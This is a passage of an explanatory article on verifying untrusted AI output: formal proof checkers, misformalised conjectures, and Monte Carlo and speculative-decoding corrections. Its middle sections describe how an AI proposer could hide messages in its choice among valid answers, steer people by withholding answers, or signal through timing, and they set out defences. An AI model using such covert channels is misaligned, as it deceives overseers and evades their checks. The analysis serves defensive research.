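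A human checks whether each specification expresses the intention, while other agents look for counterexamples. The specification is then frozen, so an agent that finds it unworkable can report the conflict but may not edit the text. The human's share is about 5,100 lines of specifications and copies, out of about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the 3,726 solver answers from the Verus projects, and the bit-vector checker accepted the other 16. In a separate test on logic programs, both checkers accepted 15,662 of clingo's proofs. Another 31 runs produced no valid proof, so their answers were not certified.

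Philipp also planted defects to find out which safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that enforces the agents' working rules let some of the planted defects through. After repairs it stopped them all, but the repairs targeted those same defects, so this doesn't show how well the software would stop new ones.

### Errors in established tools

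While testing, the agents found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. The parser in one of the checkers, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal, the base-8 notation in which 010 means 8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false, drat-trim concludes that variable 8 must be both true and false. It then accepts a one-line proof that the formula has no solution, which is valid for the formula as parsed but not for the original.

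In z3 the mistake was in the reasoning. The problem was to find a set *B* that contains 0, has no members outside {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four members after being combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but z3's answer was that no such set exists. Philipp reported the defects in z3 and clasp, the solver inside clingo, on November 18, 2026. Within three days their maintainers had closed all the reports, most with a fix.

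Sundance, a new solver that writes proofs, made a different kind of error. A script can state a condition temporarily and then withdraw it. One script stated *x* = 1, withdrew it, and then stated *x* = 2, which leaves the solution *x* = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that *x* cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for a different problem. A checker therefore has to read the original problem instead of relying on the proposer's version of it.

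Philipp's own system also had errors that the agents' tests missed. When an early version of one checker was deliberately changed to print "verified" for every proof it rejected, it still passed verification, because the verification didn't cover the printing. Four of the six reviews of one specification found faults, although the agents' validator had reported full success each time. In one case, two trusted programs split the same text into symbols differently, which allowed a false result to be accepted.

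### What remains in the trusted base

Removing the solvers and the agents' own reports from the trusted base still leaves a fairly long list:

- Isabelle's kernel and code generator, and the compilers for both sets of checkers;
- Verus's front end, which translates Rust programs into an intermediate language, and its standard library;
- parsers for the input files, some of which no human has read;
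- the code that prints verdicts;
- clingo's first step, which replaces the variables in a logic program with particular values;
- the specifications and their copies;
- the tools that keep agents from changing the specifications or hiding skipped proofs;
- the hardware, the operating system and the machine that builds the software.

Some of these components have known faults. The version of Verus that Philipp used has three bugs that let it verify a false claim about an ordinary program. Certificates don't catch these bugs, because z3 correctly answers the query Verus sends it, and the checkers rightly certify that answer. The bugs don't undermine the system's own certificates, since a checker that doesn't use Verus also accepts each of them, but someone who uses Verus to verify another program doesn't have this second check. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a large collection of problems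 in Lean, reports that Lean's kernel has also had an exploitable soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

Two checkers also give less protection than they seem to if the agents that wrote them tend to make the same mistakes. Nearly all of Philipp's agents were the same model, so two of them might misread a definition in the same way. Different kernels and solvers check the two sets of proofs, which limits the effect of shared errors in the proofs, but the specifications and parsers have no comparable protection. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair.

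The computing requirements are modest. Everything ran on one laptop, and having clingo write proofs increased its solving time by about 16%. The time to certify the Verus answers matched Verus's own in total, but not for each project. For the largest, checking took 545 seconds and Verus took 75. Checking can take longer with a smaller trusted base. The checker cake_lpr has a guarantee that extends to its machine code, whereas Philipp's fast checker relies on the Rust compiler, and cake_lpr took about eight times as long on the proofs that both checked.

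### Proofs of the wrong statement

A flawless kernel would still accept a proof of the wrong statement. The collection behind *Formal Conjectures*, which Google DeepMind maintains, has 7,559 statements in Lean, many of them open problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, statements that did not express what their authors meant. In 252 of these, the informal text was clear but the translation into Lean was wrong.

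One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + *x* + 5. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of *x*, and the coefficients above the highest power in use are zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial met the definition. A theorem about all such polynomials would have been true because there were none, and a kernel would have accepted a proof of it. Restricting the definition to powers up to the highest one in use fixed the error.

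Other errors come from the source. Erdős problem 728, one of more than a thousand questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom has put online, asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which

$$a!\,b!\ \text{ divides }\ n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

Both *a* and *b* must exceed some small fixed fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* must exceed *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. As written, the problem is trivial, because if *a* = *n*, both expressions equal *n*!*b*! and any large enough *b* works. The repaired version also requires *a* + *b* to exceed *n* by less than a slightly larger multiple of log *n*. This rules out *a* = *n* for large *n*, because *b* would have to be smaller than that multiple of log *n*, which is less than the required fraction of *n*.

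*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI solved a problem whose intended meaning was unclear. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic. It settled one version of the question, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that version. Two days later, Aristotle formally proved the version that people had by then identified as the intended one.

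Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had similar trouble with the word "density". *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes running it on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. For two of them, 125 and 741(i), its first proofs took "density" to mean the limit, as *N* grows, of the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to a set. For some sets this share keeps rising and falling and has no limit, in which case mathematicians use a lower or upper density, which always exists. Bloom's site now specifies lower density for 125 and upper density for 741(i), and the system also solved the corrected versions.

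The same system proved a version of a problem by Ben Green in which the functions take real values. Green then explained that they were supposed to take complex values. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample was valid. In all these cases people noticed the discrepancy and could redo the mathematics. If an engineer had installed a device based on the first proof, the correction might have come too late.

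*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* gives an idea of how common the problem can be. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the 200 answers that human graders could definitely mark as right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the intended question. The proofs were in ordinary language, so no kernel checked them, but the paper argues that formal verification would not have helped. Most of the misreadings arose because Aletheia did not know the site's definitions, so a system given those definitions should do better. For problem 75, though, the site had copied the question accurately and the flaw was in Erdős's own paper.

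A statement can also go wrong in the part that the proposer fills in. If a solver asked for the value of 1/2 × 2 can choose the kind of number, it could answer 0, because Lean's division of whole numbers rounds 1/2 down to 0. *Formal Conjectures* prevents this by fixing the kind of number in advance. A solver asked for the smallest number with some property might also return the phrase "the smallest number with this property", which is correct but useless. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) warns that a submission could also make its target trivial by changing a definition that the target uses. The paper either fixes the answer beforehand or, if fixing it would remove the mathematical question, drops the problem from the benchmark.

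### What review and tests can catch

The most direct protection is to have people who know both Lean and the mathematics read every statement, as *Formal Conjectures* requires. It also encourages anyone who adds a definition to test it by proving some easy facts about it, and the collection has 2,144 such test statements. If the definition of odd-coefficient polynomials had come with the test "3*x*² + *x* + 5 is one of them", the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake.

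Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean. Before trying to prove a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few terms of the published sequence. This catches many errors, but two sequences can agree for a while and then differ. For example, the largest number of regions that chords between *n* points on a circle can divide it into runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, so a test of the first five terms would not distinguish it from the powers of two. The researchers therefore also had people review the results, and counted 44 proofs as both new and correctly formalised.

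Automated provers can also help find misstated problems. If an AI quickly proves or disproves a statement that has been open for decades, the statement probably contains a mistake. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof is run regularly on the collection and that inspecting the results mainly turns up misformalisations. This method works best on errors that make a statement too easy or plainly false, because an error that leaves the problem about as hard as before produces no suspicious result.

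Even after these reviews, an audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were no easier to prove, and four could not be proved as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one of them could be mistaken for a proof of the intended statement. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* reports more faults in the same collection. For instance, Erdős problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle among a set of points, but the formal version allowed zero-area triangles with two corners at the same point.

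It also helps if someone else writes the statement before the proof exists. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes, so the company could not have adapted the question to its answer. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and the proof settles the two that involve an outside force. Readers still need to know which alternatives were settled, because they could take "solved Navier–Stokes" to mean more than that.

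Many everyday claims also depend on facts that no proof can supply. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems attach a machine-checkable proof to each answer, for example to show that a tax calculation follows the published rules. They leave out of scope whether the rules have been formalised correctly and whether the inputs are authentic, so an answer with a valid proof can still give the wrong tax if the stated income is false.

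### Choosing among acceptable answers

Suppose that the trusted base is sound and the specification expresses exactly what its author meant. A proposer may still have many acceptable answers to choose from. If there are *K* of them, its choice can carry up to

$$\log_2 K \text{ bits},\qquad \text{and}\quad \log_2 1{,}024 = 10 .$$

A graph made of ten separate parts, each with a two-colouring, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid colourings, because swapping red and blue within any part gives another. A proposer could use the colour of the first point in each part to send ten bits, or yes-or-no answers, to anyone who knew the code. A hundred such graphs would carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text, and the checker would correctly accept every colouring.

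A proposer's choice among acceptable answers can also do harm without carrying a hidden message. Suppose one of 1,024 acceptable designs has a weakness that the specification doesn't mention. A uniform random draw would return that design about one time in a thousand, but a proposer can return it every time. Philipp's specification for a proof checker leaves a similar gap, because it requires only that accepted proofs be correct. A program could meet it and still reject valid proofs under some hidden condition, or copy its input to where someone else could read it. Philipp did not build such a program, and concludes that only a review of the specification would catch the omission.

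Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. The service might send the data to the service's owner. Even without access to files or messages, it could encode information in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. A standard bill format reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes further measures. Lampson also points out that a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, while a leak usually leaves none. A proposer's choice among correct answers also usually leaves no evidence, because each answer is valid when examined alone.

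Lampson's remedy is to let the customer determine everything the service sends out through such channels. The customer works out the bill from published prices, as companies do with purchase orders, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. The equivalent for a proposer is a specification that requires a canonical answer, meaning a single standard form. If the first point in each part of the graph has to be red, only one of the 1,024 colourings remains, and the proposer's choice falls from ten bits to none. The factors of 8,051 can be correctly given as 83 × 97 or 97 × 83, which leaves one bit, and requiring the smaller factor first removes that bit.

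Requiring a canonical form adds little work when a simple procedure can convert any acceptable answer into it. Otherwise it can add a lot. For example, a user could ask for the alphabetically first satisfying assignment of a formula, but the proposer would then need a certificate that no earlier assignment works, which may be enormous.

Most theorems have many proofs, so the proposer can choose which one to give. The user can have the trusted procedure check the proof, discard it and report only the verdict. Someone who learns only that Lean accepted a fixed statement receives at most one bit, whereas someone who reads a 17-million-line proof receives a great deal of text that the proposer chose. Discarding the proof is a real loss for mathematicians, who usually want to know why a theorem is true.

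Adding conditions to the specification also helps. Each condition that halves the number of acceptable answers removes one bit of the network's choice, so going from 1,024 answers to 32 reduces that choice from ten bits to five. Conditions are most useful when they exclude the harmful answers, but somebody has to know what to exclude.

Random choice doesn't require that knowledge. In the colouring example, the trusted procedure can toss a coin for each part of the graph and swap the colours in that part if it lands heads. All 1,024 colourings are then equally likely, whatever the proposer sent. This works because the procedure can turn any valid colouring into any other. Where it can't, it might ask for 16 answers and pick one at random, but the proposer still chooses all 16, and they could all have the same weakness.

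A better method is to add random conditions, a technique Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani introduced in the 1980s for another purpose. If each answer is a string of bits, the procedure picks some positions at random and tosses a coin to decide whether they must contain an even or an odd number of ones. Any particular answer has a one-in-two chance of meeting the condition. Its chance of meeting ten such conditions is 1 in 1,024, so on average one of the 1,024 answers meets them all, and the proposer has to find it. The added conditions make the search harder. Sometimes no answer meets them all, and the procedure has to draw new ones.

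### Limiting the size of an answer

Even when nobody can check whether an answer is right, people can limit how much it can convey. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) study this in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. They use "oracle" to mean an AI that can only answer questions, and they worry that a very capable one could manipulate its readers through its answers.

In their low-bandwidth design, people write a list of possible answers beforehand and the oracle picks one. A list of 1,024 entries limits it to ten bits per question, and it cannot add any persuasive text. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if it expected nobody to read the answer, so it has no reason to try to influence a reader. *Contest*, an announcement of a prize for good questions to put to such oracles, explains that both designs work in separate episodes. The oracle gets its whole reward for one question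 before the next is asked, so it has nothing to gain from using an answer to influence later questions. *Contest* also acknowledges that these restrictions prevent people from asking whatever they like or talking a question through with the oracle.

Even a one-bit reply from an oracle, such as "approve" or "reject", can have serious consequences if the decision is about a nuclear reactor. The bits also add up across questions, so a hundred answers of ten bits each can carry 1,000 bits. A low-bandwidth oracle is therefore safest when users ask few questions and a wrong answer to any of them would be tolerable.

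### Withholding and timing

A proposer can also return nothing, so even when only one answer is acceptable, it can convey one bit by choosing whether to give that answer. Returning nothing also weakens random choice. If the user draws new random conditions each time the proposer reports failure, up to eight draws in all, the proposer can falsely report failure until a draw leads to a particular answer. This makes that answer up to eight times as likely as with a single draw.

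More seriously, a proposer can steer what people do by withholding answers. If it solves the design problems for one project and not for another, it affects which project goes ahead, even if every design it delivers is correct. Soundness does not prevent this, because it applies only to accepted answers. Completeness does not prevent it either, because it guarantees that the checker will accept a good answer, not that the proposer will supply one. Users can compare the proposer with other solvers or include problems whose answers they already know. Both methods can provide evidence of withholding, but neither guarantees against it. If a problem has certificates for "no" as well as "yes", the user can at least require one or the other and count silence as a failure.

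An answer's arrival time can also carry information. If an observer can distinguish 16 arrival times, each answer can carry up to four extra bits. Lampson describes a similar channel, in which one program affects the computer's speed and another measures it. A suitable code can get a message through no matter how small the effect is, but the message takes longer if the effect is smaller.

In principle, the trusted procedure can fix this by holding every answer until a fixed time and releasing the fallback if none has arrived. Every answer then takes as long as the slowest one permitted. That delay hardly matters for proving a theorem but would make the system useless for steering a car. Lampson expected that closing such channels could take substantial resources and suggested limiting their capacity as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven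 Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the channels completely would slow a system down unreasonably.

### How far each gap can close

More engineering makes the trusted base more reliable. A second checker, a better test or a bug report can each remove an error, usually permanently. Philipp credits AI agents with making it practical to apply such checks to every component.

People can improve a specification only as far as they can work out and write down what they want. They can do this for a factorisation, and with some effort for most theorems, but hardly at all for a good essay or a fair policy. The proposer's freedom to choose among acceptable answers is partly the same problem. People can measure that freedom in bits and reduce it without knowing which answers are harmful, but they can't be certain of excluding a harmful answer unless they can describe it.

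Reducing either problem also tends to make the other worse. The core of Philipp's specification for LRAT proofs is 26 lines of Isabelle, short enough for one person to read with care. Closing its loopholes would mean adding conditions on which proofs the checker must accept and on everything else it may do with its input. Each condition would leave the proposer less choice, but could itself contain a mistake.

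## Correcting a proposer's probabilities by rejection, importance sampling and Markov chains

Checking samples one at a time can't show whether each outcome appears as often as it should, and several kinds of scientific and engineering work depend on getting those frequencies right.

In Bayesian inference, a scientist starts with a probability for each possible explanation, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be if that explanation were true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior distribution. An astronomer who measures the mass of a black hole this way needs a collection of masses in which more probable values appear more often, because the spread of the collection gives the error bar.

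Physical simulation is similar. A molecule spends more time in low-energy shapes than in high-energy ones, and measurable properties such as its heat capacity are averages over these shapes, weighted by the time spent in each. An insurer estimating flood damage needs to weight severe storms by how often they happen. If a network generated mostly severe storms, the insurer would greatly overestimate the risk, even if each storm could occur.

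In all these cases somebody can write down the target distribution *p*, but drawing samples from it directly is hard. A neural network can supply candidates that follow a different distribution, the proposal distribution *q*. The trusted procedure corrects for the difference with the *importance weight*

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is above 1 for outcomes that the network proposes too rarely and below 1 for those it proposes too often.

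Suppose a molecule has two shapes and spends 80% of its time in shape A and 20% in shape B. A badly trained network proposes A 10% of the time and B 90%. The weight of A is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and that of B is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222. Choosing between two shapes doesn't require a network, but the same arithmetic works for a molecule with too many shapes to list.

### Throwing candidates away

Rejection sampling discards some of the candidates that the network proposes too often. The user first finds a number *M* at least as large as every importance weight. The procedure then draws *x* from *q*, accepts it with probability *w*(*x*)/*M*, and draws again if it rejects. The probability that one draw produces *x* and the procedure accepts it is

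$$q(x)\cdot\frac{p(x)}{M\,q(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{M}.$$

The *q*(*x*) cancels, so accepted candidates follow *p* whatever the network prefers. Adding up over all outcomes gives an acceptance rate of 1/*M*.

In the example, *M* is 8, so the procedure accepts every A and one B in 36 (0.222/8 = 1/36). Out of 1,000 candidates, about 100 are A and 900 are B. The procedure accepts the 100 As and 25 of the Bs, which is one candidate in eight, and 80% of the accepted candidates are As.

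The bound has to be right. If the user had chosen *M* = 4, the acceptance probability for A would be 2, which is impossible. The procedure could at most accept every A, and it would accept one B in 18, leaving 100 As and 50 Bs. A's share would be 67%.

Scientists often know *p* only up to a constant factor. A chemist can calculate from the energies that A is four times as likely as B, but turning such ratios into probabilities requires summing over every possible shape, which may be impossible. Rejection sampling works without that sum. With the values 4 and 1 in place of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights become 40 and 1.11, *M* becomes 40, and the procedure still accepts every A and one B in 36.

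### Keeping every candidate and weighting it

Importance sampling keeps all the candidates and counts some more than others. Let *h*(*x*) be the quantity that the user wants to average, such as the energy of shape *x*. The method rests on one identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)h(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x p(x)h(x)=\mathbb{E}_p[h(x)].$$

Again *q* cancels, so the weighted average over the network's candidates equals the ordinary average over the target, provided that *q* gives some probability to every outcome that *p* does.

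Malefaki and Iliopoulos (2018), in *On convergence of importance sampling and other properly weighted samples*, set out the two usual ways to estimate this average from *n* draws:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)h(x_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)h(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

Both estimates converge to the right value as *n* grows, by the law of large numbers. The second, self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight, so it also works when the user knows *p* only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels.

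To estimate the share of A, let *h* be 1 for A and 0 for B. A typical batch of ten draws contains one A and nine Bs, with weights that add up to 8 + 9 × 0.222 = 10. Both formulas give 8/10, which is correct. For a batch with two As and eight Bs, the plain formula gives 1.6, which is impossible for a share, and the self-normalised one gives 0.9. About a third of batches contain no A, and both estimates are then zero.

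The plain estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many batches is exactly 0.8, even when each batch has only ten draws. The self-normalised estimate averages about 0.55 over batches of ten draws and about 0.799 over batches of 1,000.

A few heavy weights can dominate the result, and the *effective sample size* measures how badly:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

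For the typical batch this is 10² / (8² + 9 × 0.222²), or about 1.55. Ten draws from the network are roughly as informative as one and a half draws from the target, a fraction of 0.155. If *q* matched *p*, every weight would be 1 and the result would be 10. The formula is a rule of thumb, since the exact number depends on which quantity the user is estimating.

### Building a chain

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm produces a chain of samples, each either a new candidate or a repeat of the previous one, and needs no bound or weights. Prasad (2025), in *A Critical Review of Monte Carlo Algorithms*, traces it to a 1953 physics paper by Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues. Their rule worked only if the proposer was as likely to suggest *y* from *x* as *x* from *y*. In 1970 W. K. Hastings removed that restriction, so people could design proposals freely and rely on the acceptance rule to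 preserve the target.

The rule follows from a condition on flows. Imagine a million copies of the molecule that already follow the target, with 800,000 in shape A and 200,000 in shape B. The shares will stay as they are if, at every step, as many copies move from A to B as from B to A. This is *detailed balance*. In general, with *q*(*y*|*x*) for the probability of proposing *y* from *x* and *a*(*x*, *y*) for the probability of accepting that move, it requires

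$$p(x)\,q(y|x)\,a(x,y)=p(y)\,q(x|y)\,a(y,x).$$

If the procedure accepted every proposal, 720,000 copies would move from A to B and only 20,000 from B to A. It balances the two by cutting the larger flow to the size of the smaller. It accepts every move from B to A but only 20,000 out of 720,000, or one in 36, from A to B. For any pair of states, the same reasoning gives

$$a(x,y)=\min\left(1,\frac{p(y)\,q(x|y)}{p(x)\,q(y|x)}\right).$$

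With this rule, both sides of the balance condition equal the smaller of *p*(*x*)*q*(*y*|*x*) and *p*(*y*)*q*(*x*|*y*), whatever *q* is. The rule depends on *p* only through the ratio of *p*(*y*) to *p*(*x*), so an unknown constant factor in *p* cancels.

A chain in A now moves to B with probability 0.9 × 1/36 = 0.025, and a chain in B moves to A with probability 0.1. The flows match because 0.8 × 0.025 and 0.2 × 0.1 both equal 0.02.

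A real chain approaches the target gradually from its starting state. A chain that starts in B has a 10% chance of being in A after one step, 59% after ten and 79.9% after fifty. Malefaki and Iliopoulos cite a theorem that, if proposals don't depend on the current state, the chain's distribution after *t* steps differs from the target by at most (1 − 1/*M*)^*t*, where *M* is the largest importance weight. In the example, *M* is 8 and the bound is 0.875^*t*, so the same weight that makes rejection sampling discard seven candidates in eight also determines how fast the chain converges.

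Malefaki and Iliopoulos also show that the number of times a sample repeats acts as its importance weight. The example chain stays in A for 40 steps on average and in B for 10, so it spends 80% of its steps in A. Neighbouring samples are often the same, so about 15 steps contain as much information about A's share as one independent draw.

### Drafting text for a larger model

A language model writes text by computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one token from that distribution, and repeating. A large model needs a full pass through its network for each token it generates, but it can score several tokens proposed by another source in about the time it takes to generate one.

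In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes a few tokens, the large model scores them in one pass, and a fixed rule keeps or replaces each one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias proved in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) that the resulting text has the same distribution as text from the large model alone. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues developed the method independently at DeepMind and described it in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023).

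Let A and B now be two possible next tokens. The large model gives them probabilities *p*(A) = 0.8 and *p*(B) = 0.2, and the draft model gives them *q*(A) = 0.1 and *q*(B) = 0.9. The rule accepts a drafted token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), so it always accepts A and accepts B with probability 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222. The chance that the draft is A and the rule accepts it is 0.1, and for B it is 0.9 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.2, so the rule accepts a draft with probability 0.3. This is one minus the *total variation distance* between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7.

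When the rule rejects a draft, it draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is proportional to *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*) wherever that is positive. Here the residual contains only A, so all the rejected probability of 0.7 goes to A. The output is A with probability 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, exactly as the large model specifies. For any two distributions,

$$P(\text{output}=x)=\underbrace{\min(p(x),q(x))}_{\text{accepted draft}}+\underbrace{p(x)-\min(p(x),q(x))}_{\text{replacement}}=p(x).$$

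Rejection sampling would accept only one draft in eight, because after each rejection it draws again from the same poor proposer. Speculative decoding does better because it has the large model's probability for every token and can use those probabilities to draw the replacement. But a system with those probabilities could have drawn the token without any draft, so the draft model adds speed and no new ability. Lean's kernel, in contrast, could never have found the proofs it checks. The large model is also a neural network, so speculative decoding guarantees only that the text is as good or as bad as the large model's own.

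The saving comes from accepting several tokens in a row. The rule works from left to right, and the first rejection discards the rest of the draft. If each token has the same independent chance *α* of acceptance and the draft has *γ* tokens, one pass of the large model produces on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. That is 1.42 for *α* = 0.3 and drafts of three tokens, and 3.69 for *α* = 0.8 and drafts of five. Even a hopeless draft yields one token per pass. Leviathan and colleagues found that a plain table of which word tends to follow which had an acceptance rate of about 0.2 on English–German translation, enough for a speedup of 1.25 times.

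### How much faster in practice

The first systems made generation two to three times faster, and later ones have raised the figure mainly through better drafts. *EAGLE-3* (2025) reports average speedups of about 3.5 to 5.5 times, depending on the model, and 6.47 times at best. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) drafts a whole block of tokens in a single pass instead of one after another. With Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it was up to 6.1 times as fast as ordinary generation when the model always chose its most probable token, and 3.6 to 5.1 times as fast on mathematics and programming when the model sampled at random. EAGLE-3 reached only about twice the ordinary speed in the same tests, so a speedup measured in one set-up may not carry over to another.

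*DNeo* (Sandler, Bergsma and colleagues, 2026) reports generation up to 30% faster than with DFlash-2, the successor to DFlash. Its draft model also uses the tokens that the large model has just rejected. These are normally discarded, but the large model has already processed them, and its internal results help to predict what comes next.

Commercial services handle many requests together, which leaves less spare computing power for checking drafts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, measured several methods in vLLM, a widely used system for running language models. One method's speedup with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 1.73 times for single requests to 1.21 times for 128 at once. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that speculative decoding was over 2.5 times faster than ordinary generation for a single request, but slower for more than 32 requests at once.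 But *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found larger speedups with larger batches for Llama 3.1 8B, though not for a model of about 400 billion parameters.

DeepSeek checks only the drafted tokens that are likely to be accepted, and checks fewer when the service is busy. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with live users, each user's text appeared 60–85% faster than with DeepSeek's previous drafting method on the smaller of two DeepSeek models, and 57–78% faster on the larger. The gain over plain generation is presumably greater. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with this drafter built in. DeepSeek also uses the drafter to speed up the trial answers that the model generates during training.

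Choosing which drafted tokens to check can break the guarantee if the choice depends on the tokens themselves. Suppose the small model drafts A with probability 0.1 and the large model gives A probability 0.8. If a system checked the draft only when it was A, and otherwise discarded it and let the large model draw its own token, the output would be A with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 instead of 0.8. The error is small, but the system would repeat it at every token. Cheng and colleagues avoid it by having the scheduler decide whether to check a token without using that token or any later one.

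Other designers give up exactness on purpose. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a tolerance to the acceptance rule so that fewer drafts are rejected. In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 would raise the chance of accepting B from 0.222 to 0.322, and the system would output A with probability 0.71. The draft model would then affect the system's output as well as its speed.

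Rounding errors matter less. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues claim exactness only "within hardware numerics". Liu and colleagues found that outputs varied between runs with different batch sizes, both with and without speculative decoding, and in no consistent direction.

### Networks whose probabilities are known

Rejection sampling, importance sampling and the usual form of Metropolis–Hastings all need *q*(*x*). A language model computes it as it generates text, but for many other generative networks nobody can calculate how likely a given output was.

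A *normalizing flow* is a network built to make this calculation possible. It starts with random numbers *z* from a simple distribution and passes them through a transformation that a program can reverse. If the transformation is *x* = 2*z* + 1, it spreads the values over twice the range, so the probability density at each point is half what it was:

$$q(x)=\tfrac12\,r\!\left(\tfrac{x-1}{2}\right),$$

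where *r* is the density of *z*. A flow has many learned layers in place of this single step. Each has a stretching factor that is easy to compute, and the program divides by all of them.

*A Neural Network MCMC Sampler That Maximizes Proposal Entropy* (Li, Sommer and Chen, 2020) uses a flow to propose moves for a Metropolis–Hastings chain. MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the general name for methods that sample by running such chains. The network can propose very different moves from different places, and the acceptance rule corrects for any difference between the probabilities of proposing a move and its reverse. A network rewarded only for acceptance can learn to propose tiny moves, which the rule nearly always accepts but which explore almost nothing, so the training also rewards proposals for spreading out widely.

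*Involutive* networks avoid computing *q* in a different way. An involution is a function that returns the original input when applied twice. The sampler draws random numbers *v* and feeds them into the network with the current state *x*. The network returns a new state *x*′ and new numbers *v*′, and feeding those back in returns the original pair. A simple unlearned example maps (*x*, *v*) to (*x* + *v*, −*v*), so that (3, 2) becomes (5, −2) and then (3, 2) again.

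Spanbauer, Freer and Mansinghka (2020), in *Deep Involutive Generative Models for Neural MCMC*, build learned versions from blocks that split their input in two, apply a reversible function *g* to the first half and its inverse to the second, and swap the halves. If the network neither stretches nor compresses the space overall, every move has an exact reverse, and the acceptance probability simplifies to

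$$\min\left(1,\frac{p(x')\,r(v')}{p(x)\,r(v)}\right).$$

Such a network can learn to jump directly between separate regions of high probability. Small random steps rarely cross the gap between these regions, and large random steps mostly land somewhere improbable. Spanbauer and colleagues contrast their method with neural variational inference, which can stay biased because it uses the network's approximation without such a correction.

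### Measuring colliding black holes

In gravitational-wave astronomy, a learned proposer can help with analyses that would take the trusted procedure too long to be practical alone. Two merging black holes send out ripples in space, which detectors record as a faint signal in noise. The signal depends on 15 quantities, including the black holes' masses and spins, their distance and their position in the sky. Astronomers want the posterior distribution of these quantities. They can calculate the prior and the likelihood for any proposed combination, but each calculation requires simulating a waveform, and conventional samplers need many such calculations. With one of the more detailed waveform models, these samplers would take several months to analyse one event.

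Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, trained a flow called DINGO on simulated signals. Given a real signal, it proposes combinations of the 15 quantities, typically in under a minute. The correction step then simulates the waveform for each proposal and computes the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p(d\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i\mid d)},$$

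where *d* is the recorded signal and *θ*ᵢ is a proposed combination. With 100,000 proposals per event, the whole analysis took about ten hours with the detailed model and usually less than one hour with a faster one. Unlike the steps of a chain, the proposals are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

For one event, GW151012, Dax and colleagues compared the network's estimates with those of a conventional sampler. The raw estimates differed from the sampler's by up to 53.4 units, and weighting reduced the largest difference to 2.2. Analysts treat two results as indistinguishable on this measure if they differ by no more than 2 units.

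Across 42 events, the median effective sample fraction was 10.9% with the faster waveform model and 4.4% with the detailed one. At 10.9%, the 100,000 proposals are equivalent to about 10,900 draws from the posterior. Both fractions are lower than the 15.5% in the two-shape example, where the network is nearly always wrong, but here the network has to match a distribution over 15 quantities at once. Conventional samplers often need about a hundred times as many waveform calculations for each useful sample.

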